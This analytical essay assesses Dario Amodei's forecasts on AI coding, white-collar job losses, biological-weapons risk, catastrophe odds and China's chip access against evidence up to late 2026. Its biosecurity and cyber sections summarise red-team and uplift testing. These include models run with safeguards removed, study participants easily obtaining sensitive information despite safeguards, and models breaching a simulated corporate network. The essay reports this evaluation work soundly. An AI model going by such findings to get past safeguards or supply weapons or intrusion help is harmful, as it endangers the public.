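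Amodei's January 2026 forecast about the third and fourth steps was that models might do most or all of software engineers' work from end to end in 6–12 months. The next month he told Patel that end-to-end coding was "one or two years" away, barring disasters such as a war that destroyed the chip factories. This moved his latest date from January 2027 to February 2028. Only the February forecast can be scored, because in January he said "might."

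Models may well be doing most of the work by January, though probably not all of it. By Anthropic's count, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks its staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results, so the figure may be too high. When an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken an engineer two or three days. But people still chose the goals and reviewed the code, and Claude was writing so much of it that human review had become a bottleneck.

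### Half of entry-level office jobs

Amodei's forecast about jobs comes from an interview published in Axios's *Behind the Curtain* on May 28, 2025. The article paraphrases him as saying that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years, so "wipe out" and "could" may be Axios's words. "Bloodbath" is certainly Axios's word, since it appears in the headline and the reporters' own sentences but never in a quotation from Amodei.

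Amodei described a world in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year, "and 20% of people don't have jobs," which Axios presents as one very possible scenario. He also said that AI would move from helping people with their work to doing it for them in "as little as a couple of years or less." He was blunter on Fox News, saying that "entry-level jobs will be replaced by AI systems," according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*. That quotation doesn't include a number or date.

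His unemployment figures would mean an enormous change. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) counted 170.7 million Americans in the labor force in October 2026, of whom 7.1 million were unemployed. With a labor force of that size:

- 10% unemployment is 17.1 million people, or 10.0 million more than in October
- 20% unemployment is 34.1 million people, or 27.1 million more

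The rate was last above 10% in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy.

The job losses Amodei forecast would not easily produce the unemployment he forecast. Losing half of all entry-level office jobs would add 10 million people to the unemployed only if there were 20 million such jobs, about one in eight of all jobs in the country, and nobody who lost one found other work. For unemployment to reach 20% in the same way, there would have to be 54 million entry-level office jobs, a third of all jobs. So the upper end of his range requires AI to take many senior or manual jobs as well, or to set off a deep recession.

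### The labor market so far

Unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). The labor force also shrank by 178,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The official rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it can fall when people give up looking. If AI leads enough people to give up, Amodei could be right about jobs but wrong about the unemployment rate. There is little sign of this so far. In November, 61.8% of adults were working or looking for work, a share that has hardly changed since January.

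For the unemployment rate to reach 10% by the end of May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 240,000 a month from now on. Office employment as a whole isn't shrinking either. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, have added 269,000 jobs since October 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The much smaller information sector, which includes software publishing, lost 33,000 between August and October.

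The evidence most awkward for Amodei comes from his own company. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an analysis based on 18 months of its economic research, summarized in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers whose jobs contain few. He also found no occupation in which Claude handles every task, and he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

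The headline on Lichtenberg's article, which says Amodei was wrong, is premature because his forecast has more than three years left to run. McCrory's comparison of occupations could also easily miss the effect of AI if companies respond to it by not hiring juniors instead of firing existing staff. Official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a law graduate who can't find a first job doesn't count as an unemployed lawyer. People looking for their first job made up 11% of the unemployed in October.

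In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age and occupation. They found that after generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to the least exposed ones, even when they controlled for shocks to individual firms. Employment of older workers in the same exposed occupations held steady or grew. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could explain some of the drop, because both hit technology companies at about the same time. But the pattern is consistent with the early stages of Amodei's forecast, though the drop is much smaller than the half he warned of.

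His forecast about entry-level jobs is therefore still open. Nobody publishes an official count of entry-level white-collar jobs, so anyone scoring the forecast in 2030 will need a substitute. The best available is probably the number of young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

### How his language on jobs changed

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI would "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs. That is weaker than "wipe out," because AI could completely change an accountant's job without making the accountant unemployed. But he may never have said "wipe out," so this isn't clear evidence that he softened his forecast. He also repeated the window of one to five years, which would now run until January 2031, but the fair deadline is still the original one, May 2030.

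By May 2026 he was more optimistic. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, then "everyone does the 10% of the job," and that part expands until people are ten times as productive. Lichtenberg reads this as an appeal to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. But if each worker produces ten times as much, employment holds steady only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy only five times as much, half the jobs disappear. His May remarks are therefore compatible with his original forecast. The disagreement is over how much more accounting, legal advice or software the world would buy if it were cheap.

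In June he sounded gloomier again, writing in an essay that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because it copies so much of what human minds do. Most of the essay was about what governments should do in response. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, lists his proposals: insurance for people forced into lower-paid work, tax breaks for companies that keep their staff and, if demand for human labor falls permanently, a universal basic income. The site also noted that AI executives had begun to talk less about job losses and more about productivity while their companies prepared to go public. That description fits Amodei's remarks in May better than his June essay.

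In September 2026, Anthropic published three scenarios for the American job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) drew on them to report that one in five white-collar jobs might disappear within four years. This figure covers all white-collar jobs, while Amodei's covers only entry-level ones, and it comes from a scenario rather than a forecast, so it neither replaces nor confirms his.

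In December, Amodei said the risk to employment could limit how fast the United States deploys AI, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*. He still opposed a unilateral pause by American companies. If the country does slow deployment to protect jobs, unemployment could stay well below 10% through May 2030 even if he was right about what the technology could do.

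## Have his warnings about bioweapons, catastrophe and China been borne out?

Amodei's warnings are harder to score than his forecasts about code and jobs, because the absence of a disaster doesn't show whether safeguards prevented one or none was coming. His biology warning had a deadline of July 2026 and was partly right. AI now gives novices expert-level help with biology problems on a computer, but the largest trial in a real laboratory found no clear benefit. His estimates of the chance of catastrophe are almost impossible to test, and his forecast about China extends to the end of 2027.

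### The biology warning

In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon need specialist knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply that knowledge, and found that the models of the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably." Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to supply "all the missing pieces" unless suitable guardrails were in place.

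He predicted that AI would give many more people the technical ability to carry out an attack, not that anyone would carry one out. The forecast window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. In his spoken remarks, which Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*, he left out the condition about guardrails, so senators who only listened heard a stronger forecast than the one he submitted.

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's models were approaching ASL-3, the company's safety level for models that could substantially help unskilled people develop weapons of mass destruction. According to CFR's transcript, he thought that such a model, without safeguards, would increase the number of people able to do highly destructive things from tens of thousands to tens of millions. "We may actually hit that this year," he said.

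Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, including filters that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic's policy calls for the stricter protections whenever it can't show that a model is far enough below the threshold. OpenAI soon took a similar precaution. Its *ChatGPT agent* safety report put that product in the company's "High" category for biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. So by the start of Amodei's window, two leading companies could no longer rule the danger out, but they hadn't shown that it existed.

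### What the experiments found

Better evidence comes from studies of uplift, which is how much AI help raises a person's chance of completing a harmful or difficult task. The uplift is large for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four test sets that experts had taken. The study's weaknesses are that ten people did all the written and multiple-choice questions and that everyone knew whether they had AI. Even so, an effect this large is unlikely to come from expectations alone.

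The effect nearly disappeared in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with almost no lab experience, who worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks modeled on the steps of building a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The companies' safety filters were off, so the filters can't explain the result.

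The main problem with this trial is that one more success in the AI group would have made the two groups practically equal. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, but anything from 0.74 to 2.62 was plausible. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

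Most forecasters had expected AI to help more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results were known. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the furthest off, at 40%. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median probability of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also said they would roughly double their estimate of the risk if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

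But the trial ran from June to August 2025, when Amodei's window had barely begun. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that some of the failures came from bad advice. The mid-2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The null result therefore doesn't prove that the need for practical skill will always protect us, or measure what AI could do by July 2026.

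Newer studies haven't settled this. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a biological project with either Reflection's model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The result wasn't statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says its lab trials are at an early stage. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the wider literature and focuses on how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

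### The problem with "if"

The largest AI companies put guardrails in place, so the conditions Amodei warned about never fully existed. Testing his forecast directly would require studying models without their safeguards, which companies let few outsiders do. One exception is described in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested OpenAI's latest model with and without its safeguards. SecureBio found the model highly capable on biology tests. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused one set of worrying requests. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it, and the versions with full safeguards refused throughout. The danger to the public can therefore depend on software that a company adds shortly before release.

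The safeguards are also unreliable. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite them. Developers also publish the weights of some models, which lets anyone with enough skill try to remove the safeguards. Amodei had warned the Senate about that too.

Real cases are just as hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of researchers using Claude for work that might have aided biological weapons development, and banned accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. But Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate, because the same methods can lead to vaccines.

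The forecast cannot be scored, since "substantial risk" isn't a number and the condition only partly held. Still, Amodei's extrapolation was good. In two years, AI went from giving patchy help to helping novices outscore experts on several tests. It remains unproven that AI can supply "all" the missing pieces, because some of them are skills people learn through hands-on practice.

His warning that similar misuse "may be possible" in cybersecurity has held up much better. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off and no active defenders. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical," meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding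 each step.

### A 25% chance of what?

Amodei's first well-known estimate of catastrophe came in October 2023, when he said on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" was 10–25%. The estimate covered AI systems going wrong by themselves, people or countries misusing them, AI causing conflict between countries, and society failing to cope. In September 2025, at an Axios conference in Washington, he said there was a 25% chance "that things go really, really badly."

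He didn't describe either figure as his probability of human extinction, though people often quote them that way. Both would presumably also include a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and might include a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity. He also didn't say what period either estimate covered.

The second figure is too close to the first, and its wording too different, to show that he had become more worried. His 2023 range already included 25%, and "really, really badly" could cover more outcomes than a civilization-scale catastrophe. If his best guess in 2023 was the middle of that range, 17.5%, the odds rose from about 0.21 to 0.33, or by a factor of 1.6.

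More than three years have passed since the first estimate without such a catastrophe, and this says very little about whether he was right. Suppose that the risk is spread evenly over 20 years, an assumption he never made. The chance of getting through *n* years safely is then (1 − p)^(n/20), where p is the total risk:

| Total risk over 20 years | Three safe years | Ten safe years | Twenty safe years |
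|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 25% | 96% | 87% | 75% |

Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely should now favor the lower one by about 1.03 to 1. Even after twenty safe years, the ratio would be only 1.2 to 1. If the danger comes mostly from powerful AI, which hasn't arrived, the early years are even weaker evidence. We therefore have to judge his number by the arguments for it.

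### Marketing, or not worried enough?

Some critics think the warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end civilization implies that it is powerful. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026) reports this charge alongside criticism from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang accused leaders of having a "God complex," but he was objecting to their forecasts about jobs. He also sells chips to the companies Amodei would like to slow down, and wants to sell more to China.

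Amodei replied that he discusses remedies in every interview and that social media reduces him to three-second clips. He said his message was that "no doom is coming, but this is something we should see coming." That summary is odd, given that he has put the chance of disaster at one in four. He may have meant only that people can still prevent disaster, or he may have been thinking mainly of jobs.

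Amodei's warnings could be true even if, as critics charge, he makes them for marketing. A government institute with no commercial stake has confirmed that the danger of cyber misuse is real. Nobody can confirm his 25% estimate of catastrophe in the same way, so a reader who suspects his motives has more reason to discount it.

Other critics think Amodei isn't worried enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superhuman AI with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Amodei's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). If Amodei's 25% were spread evenly over 20 years, the risk in the first ten would be about 13%, and that figure covers every kind of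 catastrophe, not only extinction.

Critics also say Amodei doesn't act as if he believes his own estimate of the risk. In November 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also noted that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. In October, Yoshua Bengio, the AI pioneer who testified beside Amodei in 2023, had urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies.

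Amodei had raised this objection himself in his Senate testimony, asking why anyone who believed in such risks would develop AI. He answered that the benefits could be enormous, that if the United States stopped it would hand the technology to its adversaries, and that the best protections often need powerful AI themselves. The main question is whether Anthropic reduces the risks of the race by more than it adds to them by speeding it up. A person could consistently believe in a 25% risk and still run Anthropic if every other company would move just as fast without it, but the same belief is a reason to stop if Anthropic's success makes its rivals hurry. His recent deliberate delays suggest that he takes this second possibility seriously, although they have been short.

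### DeepSeek, chips and China

The claim about adversaries depends on how close China is. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with models that seemed nearly as good as the best American ones and far cheaper to train. In his essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Amodei argued that its V3 model was an expected point on the falling cost curve. His reasoning was:

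- a year of normal progress makes a given ability about 4x cheaper
- V3 was somewhat weaker than the American models of a year earlier, worth perhaps another 2x
- so a cost about 8x lower would be exactly on trend

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $40 million to train, which fits the rough figure Amodei disclosed, then DeepSeek's V3 would have cost $5 million on trend. DeepSeek reported about $6 million. Amodei was explaining something that had already happened, so this doesn't count as a forecast, but his explanation has held up well.

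He was more worried that a Chinese company had done it. At the Council on Foreign Relations he said that until recently only three to five companies could build frontier models, all of them American, and that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to "go toe to toe" with them in engineering. Others have followed, so he was right that DeepSeek was more than a one-off. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models with published weights on one independent index in early December 2026. Alibaba claims that its Qwen4-Max rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

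Amodei forecast in the essay that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026–2027. He expected both the United States and China to have such AI if China could get that many chips. If well-enforced export controls prevented that, he expected only the United States and its allies to have it, at least for a while.

This is open until December 31, 2027, and the evidence so far is mixed. In the essay, Amodei put DeepSeek close to American models that were 7–10 months older. Almost two years later, the best Chinese models are still some months behind, so the controls haven't obviously widened the gap in time. They may have widened the gap in ability, because progress is faster now. At METR's latest rate, with the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, a seven-month lag means the leader can handle tasks almost four times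 as long. At the seven-month doubling time METR measured in early 2025, the same lag meant tasks twice as long. American companies also have stronger models they haven't released.

China's supply of the best chips seems to have been well short of what Amodei thought it would need. A US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 into China in 2024, though the true number could have been as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. China also got weaker chips that Nvidia could sell legally. These figures fit Amodei's view that smuggling could supply a company like DeepSeek but would be very hard at the scale of millions of chips. Smuggling hasn't stopped, however. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate that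 he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News.

The controls haven't stayed as strict as Amodei wanted, either. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a much stronger chip than it had been allowed to export before. This forecast is nearly as hard to test as the one about biology, because Amodei can blame weak controls if China catches up in 2027, and supporters of chip sales can say the sales did no harm if it doesn't.

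Huang has argued the opposite for years. In May 2025 he called the controls "a failure", arguing that they had shut Nvidia out of much of the Chinese market and pushed China to develop its own chips. Amodei partly agrees. He told the Council that the controls might have "the impact of stimulating China" and that the gap in hardware would eventually close. But he said that Nvidia was about four years ahead of Huawei, that China would need ten or twenty years to catch up, and that the next ten would decide who dominated AI. His argument therefore depends on his timeline for powerful AI. A delay of a few years is extremely valuable if powerful AI comes by 2029, but if it comes in the 2040s, the controls will by then have helped China build a chip industry that no longer needs Nvidia.
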